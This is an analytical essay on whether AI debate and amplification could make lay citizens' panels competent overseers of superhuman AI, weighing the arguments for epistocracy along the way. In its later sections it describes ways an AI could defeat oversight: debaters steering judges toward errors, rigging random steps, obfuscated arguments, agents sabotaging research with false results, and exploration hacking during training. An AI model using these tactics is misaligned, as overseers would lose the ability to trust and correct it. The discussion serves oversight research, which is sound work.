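# Whether debate and amplification could make lay publics competent overseers of superhuman AI

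## What lay oversight of superhuman AI would involve

Lay oversight of artificial intelligence is the supervision of AI systems by people with no special training in the subject at hand. Developers already routinely do something similar when they ask people which of a model's outputs they prefer and use the answers to train it further, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works well enough while people can tell good work from bad, but it gets harder when the system is better at the task than the person judging it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether the code will run.

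A system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms even experts. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that an oversight method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. A lay overseer faces this problem sooner than an expert does, because a system needs less ability to outperform a layperson.

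*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a person can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot perform others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In a third group, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find, even with the whole answer in view. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls such tasks "beyond human scale" and gives examples that include economic policy, the security of a large computer network and the design of a transit system. Electorates and city councils also decide on economic policy and transit systems, so the technical problem overlaps with the older political question of whether people who do not understand a subject should have the final say on it.

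### Two jobs for an overseer

People who oversee AI may do either of two jobs. In the first, they supply judgments that train or check a system. For example, a rater says which of two answers is better, or an auditor reviews an action that an automated filter has flagged. Each judgment has little effect on its own, and the rater has no say in how the developer uses it. In the second job, people have the authority to decide what a system may do, including which principles it must follow, whether a company may release it, and whether a city may act on its advice.

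Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish the technical problem of how to build given constraints into an AI system from the normative problem of what those constraints should be, and complain that the literature often conflates the two. RLHF belongs to the technical problem. A company could collect ratings from a million ordinary people and still make every decision about what the system should do, because it wrote the instructions that the raters follow. Conversely, a public body could settle the principles and leave all the rating to specialists.

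At present, AI companies make most of the decisions. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small team at Anthropic wrote the January 2026 "constitution", which sets out the values its Claude models should follow, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let in independent evaluators, but Landemore and Tang (2026) object in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the companies would both engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, to set the pace of development.

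Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a more modest plan for the United States. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would take a three-month briefing, serve for two years and choose three constitutions from a pool of submissions. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three. The council would have real authority, but only over the terms of those contracts. California's approach is weaker. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), the state planned video discussions for June 2026 in which a random and representative group of residents would consider the economic effects of AI and pass their priorities to the government. These priorities would not be binding, though officials may find them awkward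 to ignore.

Researchers designed some of the best-known aids to human judgment for training AI systems, which matters when someone proposes using them to help people make decisions. In the scheme of Irving and colleagues, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge during training. Afterward, the trained system can simply give its answer without a debate. Because human time is expensive, the developer may also train a second model to predict the human verdicts and let it judge most of the debates. A public body that wanted to decide for itself would need to have the systems debate in front of it.

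*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) argues that training by debate might be enough when a few mistakes do little damage and further training can correct them. But many decisions that people would want a public to make are one-off and hard to reverse.

### A flood barrier

Suppose a low-lying port city asks an AI system to design a flood barrier across its estuary. The system returns several thousand pages, including drawings of the foundations and gates, rules for when to close the gates, and a forecast of storm surges for the next century. A panel of randomly chosen residents has the final decision on whether to approve the design. No panel member could assess it alone, and the city's engineers can follow only parts of it.

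The case is invented, but similar panels already exist. Political scientists call random selection of members sortition, and they usually pair it with deliberation, or reasoned discussion among those selected. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* cites a count by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, of almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, some of them on urban planning and infrastructure investment.

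The barrier raises questions of fact, such as whether the gates will hold against the surges they are designed for, how often they will jam, what the barrier will cost and how much marsh it will drain. It also raises questions of value, such as what chance of failure the city should accept, whether it should spend the money on something else, and whose houses may stay outside the wall.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that assemblies articulate values and acceptable levels of risk, and that specialists diagnose technical incidents. That division is sensible when the two tasks can be done separately. They are harder to separate for the panel, which casts one vote on one design. A member who thinks a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of flooding is acceptable still needs to know whether this barrier keeps the risk that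 low. The technical methods also differ in how they treat values. Buhl and colleagues restrict their proposal to conceptual and empirical questions and exclude value judgments, whereas Christiano and colleagues say that a person who combines partial answers into a complete one is usually weighing both facts and values.

### Debate, amplification and assisted deliberation

In debate, two AI systems receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the debater who said the most useful true thing. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes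 only two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports or compare everything about the two places, because the debaters follow a single line of disagreement until they reach a small question the judge can settle, called the leaf question. In the flood panel's case, a dispute over whether the gates will close in time might narrow to one figure in a table of motor tests. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF.

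In amplification, a person faced with a question too large to answer breaks it into smaller ones, copies of an AI assistant answer those, and the person puts the answers together. In the full method, iterated amplification, developers then train the assistant to produce the combined answer directly, which gives the person a better assistant for the next round. Christiano and colleagues give the example of finding the largest risks in carrying out the plan in a hundred-page design document, which is very nearly the panel's task. The panel might ask what happens if one gate sticks, how far back the surge records go, and who operates the gates at night. An assistant could split each of these again until every piece depends on an isolated fact in the documents. Unlike debaters, the assistants don't have to defend an answer to the main question. But somebody has to ask the right smaller questions,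 and a person who has never heard of scour under foundations may not think to ask about it.

AI-assisted deliberation helps a group find a shared position. The best-documented example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built from language models at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the procedure. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several candidate statements for the whole group. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks winners by a simulated ranked-choice election. The members choose among these statements and write criticisms of the winning one, which the system then revises. A flood panel could use this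 to form a view on cost and on the houses outside the wall. The machine looks for a statement the members will endorse, but no step tests whether the statement is true, so the panel would need to combine it with another method to judge whether the gates will hold.

### Competence and rule by the knowledgeable

A lay judge is a person without training in a subject who must decide which answer or action is right. Unaided competence is how reliably that person judges a class of questions alone, and aided competence is how reliably they do so with the AI tools. Suppose that panel members get 55 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about flood barriers right on their own (their unaided competence), and 80 right after reading a debate on each (their aided competence). Both figures apply only to that class of questions, so they don't show how well the panel would judge questions about vaccines. The aided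 figure also depends on the tool, and could fall if the tool changed. The experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* relies on the same contrast, since it uses tasks on which human specialists succeed while unaided people, and the AI systems of the time, fail.

Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable or competent. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* defines it as rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions, and extends the term to rule by an AI that would decide better than any humans. The philosopher Jason Brennan bases the case for epistocracy on what he calls the competence principle, a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or by an incompetent body. In the port city, an epistocrat would remove or dilute the panel's vote and give more power to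 hydraulic engineers and perhaps economists. Steingrüber and Baum instead call an approach to AI epistocratic if it defers to experts in ethics and other normative questions. Someone who knows how water behaves may not know what a city owes its poorer districts, so an argument for giving power to one kind of expert does not automatically apply to the other.

Some defenders of democracy value it partly because it makes good decisions. Vandamme (2019) describes the worry that this exposes them to an "epistocratic challenge", in which they may have to concede that the knowledgeable would decide better. Debate and amplification suggest a reply that was hardly available before, namely that the public's competence is not fixed. Aided competence might then remove the main reason for giving oversight to the knowledgeable. If the panel, with help, judged the barrier as reliably as the engineers do,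 it would be hard to exclude its members for not understanding barriers. But the engineers can use the tools too, and they may need to if the design is also beyond their understanding.

The other question is whether the aid gives authority to the tool builder, meaning whoever trains the AI systems and sets the protocol. The protocol is the set of fixed rules for who speaks, what they may cite, which question reaches the human and how the answers are combined. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that an exchange may establish a true claim and still steer the overseer towards a chosen interpretation of it. Landemore observes that the AI models that would summarise public opinion are not neutral, and that a single model's draft would trace back to the company that built it. *Building Political Superintelligence*, a commentary otherwise hopeful about AI as a tool for citizens, points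 out that companies can alter such models remotely at any time, which nobody could do with a printed book.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that AI-made summaries of what a public thinks can help that public understand itself, but that deferring to them would be a new form of epistocracy. The flood panel could face a milder version of this problem without deferring to any summary. Its members might judge every leaf question correctly, and the outcome might still depend on which questions the builder's protocol gave them.

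## The argument for rule by the competent, and which premise AI help would change

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving most adults a vote and giving two or more to people whose work or education suggested superior intelligence, such as foremen, bankers, lawyers and university graduates. A poor man who had educated himself to the same level could claim the extra votes by passing an examination. Mill did not want wealth itself to earn extra votes, and he capped the scheme so that the educated could not outvote everyone else in the interest of their own class.

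In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan draws on decades of surveys to argue that many voters know very little about the parties and policies they choose between. He calls the apathetic ones hobbits. He calls the more engaged ones hooligans, because they follow politics the way fans follow a team and look for evidence that supports their own side.

Brennan's competence principle comes from an analogy with juries. Suppose a jury convicts a defendant after paying no attention to the trial, or because its members believe a bizarre conspiracy theory. Brennan thinks the defendant has a complaint even if he is guilty, since nobody should lose his liberty through a decision made like that. Electorates also impose their decisions by force on people who cannot opt out, so Brennan extends the right to a competent decision to elections. The principle covers bodies that are generally incompetent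 and single decisions that a normally competent body makes ignorantly, irrationally or in bad faith.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund, a critic of epistocracy, divides the case for rule by the wise into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know those answers better than others do, and their knowledge gives them a right to rule. Estlund is willing to grant the first two but denies that the third follows from them, and he calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what a patient ought to eat and still have no right to control the patient's diet. He holds that coercive power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are.

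Put together from these texts, the argument for epistocracy runs roughly as follows:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, by a standard that does not depend on who voted for them.
2. The competence principle is true, so people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high.
3. Most citizens, left to themselves, are not competent to make many of these decisions.
4. No help that a society could realistically give them would make them competent.
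5. A body chosen or weighted for its knowledge would be competent, and would still decide better after counting the harm that the selection does.
6. So political power should depend on knowledge.

Premise 4 is seldom stated separately. Most readers could take it for granted when the available remedies were schools and newspapers. This is the premise that aided competence contradicts. Someone who believes in debate or amplification can accept every survey that Brennan cites, because the people surveyed did not have these tools. They can also accept the competence principle, and even use it to argue that a government which asks the public to decide hard questions owes them this help.

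### Good enough, or better than the alternative

The argument has two easily confused versions. On the threshold version, a judge must be good enough, and anyone who is good enough may take part. On the comparative version, the better judge should rule, however good the other one is. Brennan's jury example supports the threshold version, since courts do not dismiss an adequate jury because a panel of retired judges would be right more often. But his conclusion in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* is comparative. He grants that epistocracy is not perfectly just, and prefers it because it is less unjust than universal suffrage and probably produces more just outcomes.

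Much depends on the version. Suppose hydraulic engineers and the residents on the port city's flood panel answer the same yes-or-no questions about the barrier, and the city requires an accuracy of at least 0.65.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Engineers | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without help, only the engineers pass the threshold, so the threshold version excludes the residents. With help, both groups pass, and the threshold version no longer excludes the residents. The comparative version still does, because the engineers used the tools too and are still ahead. Help would defeat the comparative version only if it had the more unusual effect of improving the residents so much more than the engineers that the gap closed.

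An epistocrat might answer that the threshold should rise, just as a surgeon whose skills were acceptable in 1900 would be incompetent today. If tools bring engineers to 0.85, perhaps the city should now demand 0.75, and the residents fail again. This reply has some force, but a threshold that rises whenever the experts improve amounts to the comparative version of the argument. To keep the two versions distinct, the epistocrat has to base the threshold on something other than expert performance, such as the error rate that people could reasonably be asked to accept, given what a failed barrier would do to them.

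The threshold version of the argument withstands Estlund's objection better than the comparative version, but AI help threatens it more. Brennan tries to avoid the expert/boss fallacy by claiming less than Mill did. He argues only that the incompetent have no right to impose their decisions on others, not that the wise may rule because they are wise. His objection applies to people below a threshold of competence, and AI help may lift them above it. If the epistocrat falls back on the comparative version, the help matters less, but the epistocrat must again answer Estlund by explaining why a judge with an accuracy of 0.85 may command one with 0.70.

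Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard, which requires that every reasonable person could accept an arrangement, would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. If he is right, the standard gives no reason to prefer democracy. The comparative version would then have to be judged on its results, including what is lost by excluding people.

### How small a gap is worth an exclusion

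In the invented example, the residents make 45 mistakes in 100 decisions without help, and the engineers make 25. With help, the residents make 30 and the engineers make 15. Handing the decisions to the engineers therefore prevents 20 mistakes without help but only 15 with it. This weakens the case for excluding the residents, because the mistakes prevented have to make up for the exclusion. An epistocrat could still point out that the ratio of the residents' mistakes to the engineers' rises from 1.8 to 2 with help.

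Let *g* be the gap in accuracy, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *C* the harm of exclusion per decision. Exclusion is worthwhile only if *g* × *L* is greater than *C*. With a gap of 0.15, the harm of exclusion must be less than 15% of the loss from a wrong decision. No single gap is therefore small enough to rule out exclusion in every case. A gap of 0.02 might matter more in a decision about a flood barrier, where a mistake could flood a district, than a gap of 0.20 would in a decision about park benches. But *C* probably rises with the stakes too, since having no say about the barrier is worse than having no say about the benches.

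Part of the harm of excluding people is that decisions get worse. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* grants that people may not be the best judges of their own interests, but argues that a discussion of those interests needs to include them. Privileged groups already tend to avoid inconvenient facts about the disadvantaged, and can do so more easily when the disadvantaged are absent. Officially labeling people incompetent also gives everyone else a reason to discount what they say. If the engineers scored 0.85 with residents taking part and would score only 0.78 without them, the real gap in the example is 0.08.

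It also matters who would be excluded. Estlund's demographic objection is that educated people may share other features that damage their judgment enough to cancel the benefit of their education. Access to education depends on race and class, and people's social position biases them even when they mean well. Brennan accepts that competence tests would exclude disadvantaged groups disproportionately. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* reports that black and Hispanic Americans score lower than non-Hispanic whites on tests of political knowledge, that women score lower than men, and that unequal resources explain much of these gaps.

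The demographic objection succeeds on results alone only if the experts' mistakes do enough extra harm to offset their smaller number. In the example, an engineer's average mistake would have to be more than 1.8 times as harmful as a resident's without help (45 ÷ 25), and more than twice as harmful with help (30 ÷ 15). That could happen if the engineers' errors mostly harmed the poorer streets outside the wall. But contrary to what a supporter of the panel would expect, help makes the objection slightly harder to sustain on these numbers.

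Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy escape the demographic objection altogether, and that against the rest it relies on questionable empirical assumptions. Enlightened preference voting, one of the schemes in *Against Democracy*, is a plausible candidate for escaping it. Everybody votes, takes a short test of political knowledge, and gives details such as income, sex and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population, with the same demographics, would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, and that estimate decides the outcome. No group loses influence through low turnout or low scores. Estlund answers such adjustments by arguing that some distorting feature may accompany education without appearing in the data. Well-informed poor people may differ from other poor people in unmeasured ways, so the estimate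 could reflect the preferences of an unusual minority.

Gibbons argues in *Are there demographic objections to democracy* that the reasoning behind the demographic objection to epistocracy also threatens democracy. Actual electorates are unrepresentative too, because some groups vote more than others. A randomly chosen panel is more representative than either kind of electorate.

The demographic worry also concerns long-term effects that accuracy figures don't measure. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, one legislator objected to educational qualifications for voting because a state could leave the formerly enslaved uneducated. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* uses this example to argue that people who hold power because of unequal education need no special malice to keep it, since they only have to leave things as they are. The same could happen with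 AI tools, because people given power for judging well with AI help would have little reason to pay for everyone else's access.

Even where the comparative version of the argument succeeds, it supports unequal weight more readily than exclusion. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 how to weight votes so that a group is right as often as possible, assuming that members want the same thing and err independently. Each vote should count in proportion to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's accuracy, so anyone with an accuracy above 0.5 gets some weight. Without AI help, an engineer's vote should count about 5.5 times as much as a resident's, and six residents who agree can outweigh one engineer. With help, the ratio falls to about 2, and three residents are enough. Mill, who proposed extra votes for the educated, might have welcomed this result. The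 independence assumption fails, though, when residents all read the same AI debate.

### Experts as lay people

The example so far rests on the assumption that engineers judge well, but they too may be unable to evaluate a design from a superhuman system. A defender of the panel could then say that everyone is a lay judge and that expertise no longer gives anyone a claim to rule.

Mathematics provides a recent case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Readers had to find any errors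 in the rest themselves.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal at the frontier of mathematics. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the faults, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Infobae's article, from late November, also cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who predicted that most of the results would prove correct or fixable and that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had not been checked in Lean.

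Some specialists could not follow the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his own favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. One manuscript contains a proof meant to settle whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same batch, so a reader who understood all 62 pages would still be taking part of it on trust.

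In these cases mathematicians were in something like the position of a lay judge, but they were still much better placed than the public. One example is the 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spaced. The proof has a Lean version, which a computer can check, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. A number theorist can read those lines and see whether the computer checked the right claim, while a lay person can run the same check but wouldn't understand the claim it confirmed.

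Experts have found a fault of this kind. A Cambridge team showed that the Lean proof of an earlier OpenAI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the published one. Physicists who assessed a later 1,147-page manuscript from OpenAI on quantum theory mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the claims in ordinary language, according to a hostile blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. As computers take over the long part of the checking, the human part may shrink to a few short questions, but so far answering them has required training.

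The reply that experts are lay people too therefore weakens the threshold version of the argument more than the comparative one. If the engineers fall below 0.65 on a superhuman design, the competence principle rules out a committee of engineers as well as a panel of residents, but the engineers could still be more reliable than the residents. Flood barriers may also be harder to check than mathematics, because no program can certify that a model of the sea is right.

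Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of legitimate government assume the governed can follow the reasons they are given, recognise arbitrary treatment and assess an authority's record. These abilities require the governors and the governed to have roughly similar minds. A committee of experts that could not assess an AI's record would be no better able than the public to hold it to account, so Rost's argument should worry epistocrats as well as democrats.

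### Attention and partisanship

AI help can make voters more accurate only if they use it, and they have little selfish reason to do so. Economists call this problem rational ignorance, following Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). If the better policy is worth £1,000 to a voter whose ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election, working out which policy is better is worth a tenth of a penny to that voter. Even if an AI tool cut the work from ten hours to ten minutes, those ten minutes would be worth more to most voters than a tenth of a penny. Voters who care about other people have more reason to do the work. If a million citizens stand to gain £1,000 each, the expected benefit of a correct vote is £1,000. The problem is therefore worst for selfish voters and for those who never think about the odds.

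Voters have long used shortcuts such as party labels and newspaper endorsements in place of detailed knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy's Information Problem*, Ross (2025) is hopeful that well-regulated language models could provide better shortcuts, fitted to each person's needs. He accepts that some citizens will lack the time or motivation to use them, but suggests that politicians might still behave better because journalists and rival candidates could use the same information against them. This is a reasonable case for more accountable politicians, but it concedes most of the epistocrat's point about voter competence, since citizens who don't use the models would stay ignorant.

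A small panel has much less of this problem. If the other 24 members of a 25-person panel vote at random, a member's vote decides the outcome about 16% of the time. Cities can also pay panel members and give them days to study. So AI help weakens the epistocrat's argument more when a few chosen citizens use it than when a whole electorate is free to ignore it.

Motivated reasoning, the habit of reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants, is harder to fix with a smaller group. A resident who hates the mayor can ask an assistant for the best case against the mayor's barrier and stop there. Debate at least shows the judge the opposing case, although the judge may still favour the side they already supported. Evidence from ordinary politics is mixed. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood (2019) showed Americans fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims, even his supporters' beliefs became more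 accurate, but they did not think much less of him. Better information may similarly correct a judge's beliefs about the barrier's gates without changing their vote.

Brennan could also reply that if competence depends on using the help, then power could depend on using it too. *Against Democracy* discusses the philosopher Claudio López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery, in which the state picks thousands of citizens at random and lets them vote only after they complete exercises to build their competence. If AI debates replaced those exercises, the lottery would look very much like the flood panel. Brennan counts the lottery as a form of epistocracy, while supporters of citizens' assemblies would call the panel democratic. They agree about what the members should do, but disagree about whether people outside the panel should keep some power over it, for instance by electing the council that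 set it up.

### Rule by the AI itself

On the comparative version of the argument, if the AI judges better than any of the engineers, then it should rule instead of them. Sean Donahue considers this possibility in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI.

Some objections to rule by the competent would be weaker if the ruler were an AI. The demographic objection is that educated voters share the biases of their class. An AI belongs to no class, though it may well have biases from its training data or its maker. No citizen gets more votes than a neighbour, so nobody is insulted by an official ranking. The AI also needs no payment for its attention. Estlund's question of what makes the expert the boss seems to hold up better than the other objections. Rost applies it directly to superintelligent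 systems, and adds that citizens with no effective way to contest such a ruler would be dominated by it even if it never harmed them.

Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. A country whose citizens came to see that slavery was wrong and abolished it has achieved something together. If they had abolished it on the instructions of a wise machine, the enslaved would have been just as free, but the country could hardly take the same credit. This loss of shared achievement is the same however accurate the AI is.

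An obvious difficulty is deciding how much this achievement is worth. Few people in the port city would accept a flood so that their community could take credit for its own decisions, and those who drowned would have no share in that credit. Donahue's objection is more persuasive as one consideration against exclusion when the gap is small than as a reason to accept a gap of any size. It also requires the panel to understand the reasons for its choice. Residents who approve the barrier because they understand why the gates will hold have done some of the deciding themselves, and the city can claim the decision as its own. If they merely pick the debater who sounds more confident, it is hard to say what the city has achieved, even when they pick correctly.

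## How debate lets a weak judge check a strong argument

Debate is meant to make the flood panel more competent by narrowing a hard question to a small one that its members can answer. If the debaters agree about everything else, the answer to the small question also settles the hard one.

The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater with a false answer has to make false statements to defend it, and the opponent needs to expose only one. A debater may ignore nine good points and attack the tenth, whereas speakers in debating competitions lose marks for leaving points unanswered. A debater who drops one line of argument to start another loses. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie.

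This rule is awkward when a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters then state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

The board game Go shows why a single line of argument can be enough. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good. But if another professional plays the strongest reply and the two finish the game, the beginner can count the score. That game is only a tiny fraction of those that could have followed, but when both players are strong, its result is evidence about how the others would have gone.

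### What a weak judge can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues state this idea mathematically using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the question doubles in length, such a program might take four or eight times as long, but its running time cannot keep doubling with every letter added.

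Working alone, this judge can solve only fairly easy problems. If one AI system proposes answers, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two debaters and enough turns, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win a game of Go of limited length between perfect players. So a judge who can do only short, routine checks can reach the right verdict on problems that would take far longer than a lifetime to solve directly, if both debaters always make the best possible move.

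Counting prime numbers is a simple example. Suppose Alice, a debater, claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. To check this alone, the judge would have to test every number. Instead, Alice must say how many of the primes lie below 500,000 and how many above. The judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

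Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The program that stands in for the judge never gets tired or confused, and the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Reading 23 bits out of a million

Human judges have limited time, so the amount of a debate they have to read matters. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits (single 0s and 1s) that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. They use a method called cross-examination to show that this number is very small.

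The method applies to any computation laid out as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, produces a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Everyone knows in advance how the circuit is wired. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. He can also name the final gate if her own figure there contradicts her answer.
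3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then reads Alice's value for that gate and for its two inputs.
4. If Alice got the gate wrong, Bob wins. If she got it right, and the final gate does not contradict her, she wins.

Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The three values add one bit each, for a total of 23. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. For a billion gates the total is 33, so the judge reads only ten more bits even though Alice writes a thousand times as much.

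Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to essentially everything in PSPACE by having Alice also write out the judge's reasoning and Bob look for an error in it. If judging an ordinary debate would take a program with a billion gates, the judge can read 33 bits of Alice's account of that program instead of running it. This cannot be improved much, because when the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least the logarithm of the question's length. Choosing at random which bits to read hardly helps.

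In the port city, the claim that the gates will hold might rest on a computer simulation of a severe storm. Alice writes out the whole simulation, and Bob points to one operation in it. The panel might see, in ordinary numbers rather than bits, that the water at gate 4 stood at 3.10 metres, that the next step adds 0.04, and that Alice wrote 3.41, a mistake any resident could spot.

But the theorem covers only how many bits the judge reads, not whether a person can understand them. A gate's address means nothing without the wiring diagram, and the theorem does not count the effort of consulting it. A resident might need an afternoon to make sense of 23 bits in an unfamiliar notation, but only half a minute to read a clear paragraph containing thousands. The verdict also shows only that the program ran correctly. The debaters would still have to argue in ordinary language about whether the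 program is a good model of the estuary.

Forecasting storms raises another difficulty because a realistic forecast includes chance. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could choose the random part of each step so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is wildly improbable. In a century of simulated weather, each day might be believable even though no severe storm ever occurred. An opponent could sometimes expose this by finding a statistic that behaves strangely over the whole run, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a statistic always exists.

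### What has to be true of the judge and the debaters

The judge has to answer the leaf question reliably. Good average accuracy is not enough, because a dishonest debater will steer towards questions the judge gets wrong. This happened in an experiment by Irving and colleagues in which the judge was an image-recognition program. Two debaters argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing six of its pixels between them. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and picked the right answer in 88.9% of debates. The lies that still worked mostly relied on a few confusions, such as passing off a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. People also make systematic errors that a debater could exploit.

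The debaters also need to be about equally able, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Developers can match the debaters by having the same model play both sides. Speaking first may still help or hurt a debater, but developers can measure this effect and hold each debate twice with the order reversed.

Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the winning move with the computing power it has. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains.

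Buhl and colleagues include conditions like these in a sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to establish four things:

- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
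- Debaters at that point are nearly always honest.
- The error rate will stay low after the company starts using the agent, because training continues.
- The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first of these is hard to establish because a model might hold back during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. If the model never tries a certain counterargument, training cannot reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out robustly. They also assume, rather than show, that the human judgments are reliable enough, and they do not think their sketch can yet support a strong argument that a system is safe.

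### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Take a number that is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob is sure that at least one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which. Alice then divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones. If an argument has ten parts at every stage and only one of them is false, four rounds of guessing will find the flaw once in 10,000 debates on average.

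An obfuscated argument contains so many small claims that an opponent can know one is false without being able to find it. For example, a debater could defend the barrier's foundations with 10,000 small claims about soil, bolts and currents. The opponent might notice that together the claims imply that the structure weighs less than the steel in it, and still be unable to find the false one. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that such arguments had emerged in experiments without anyone planning them.

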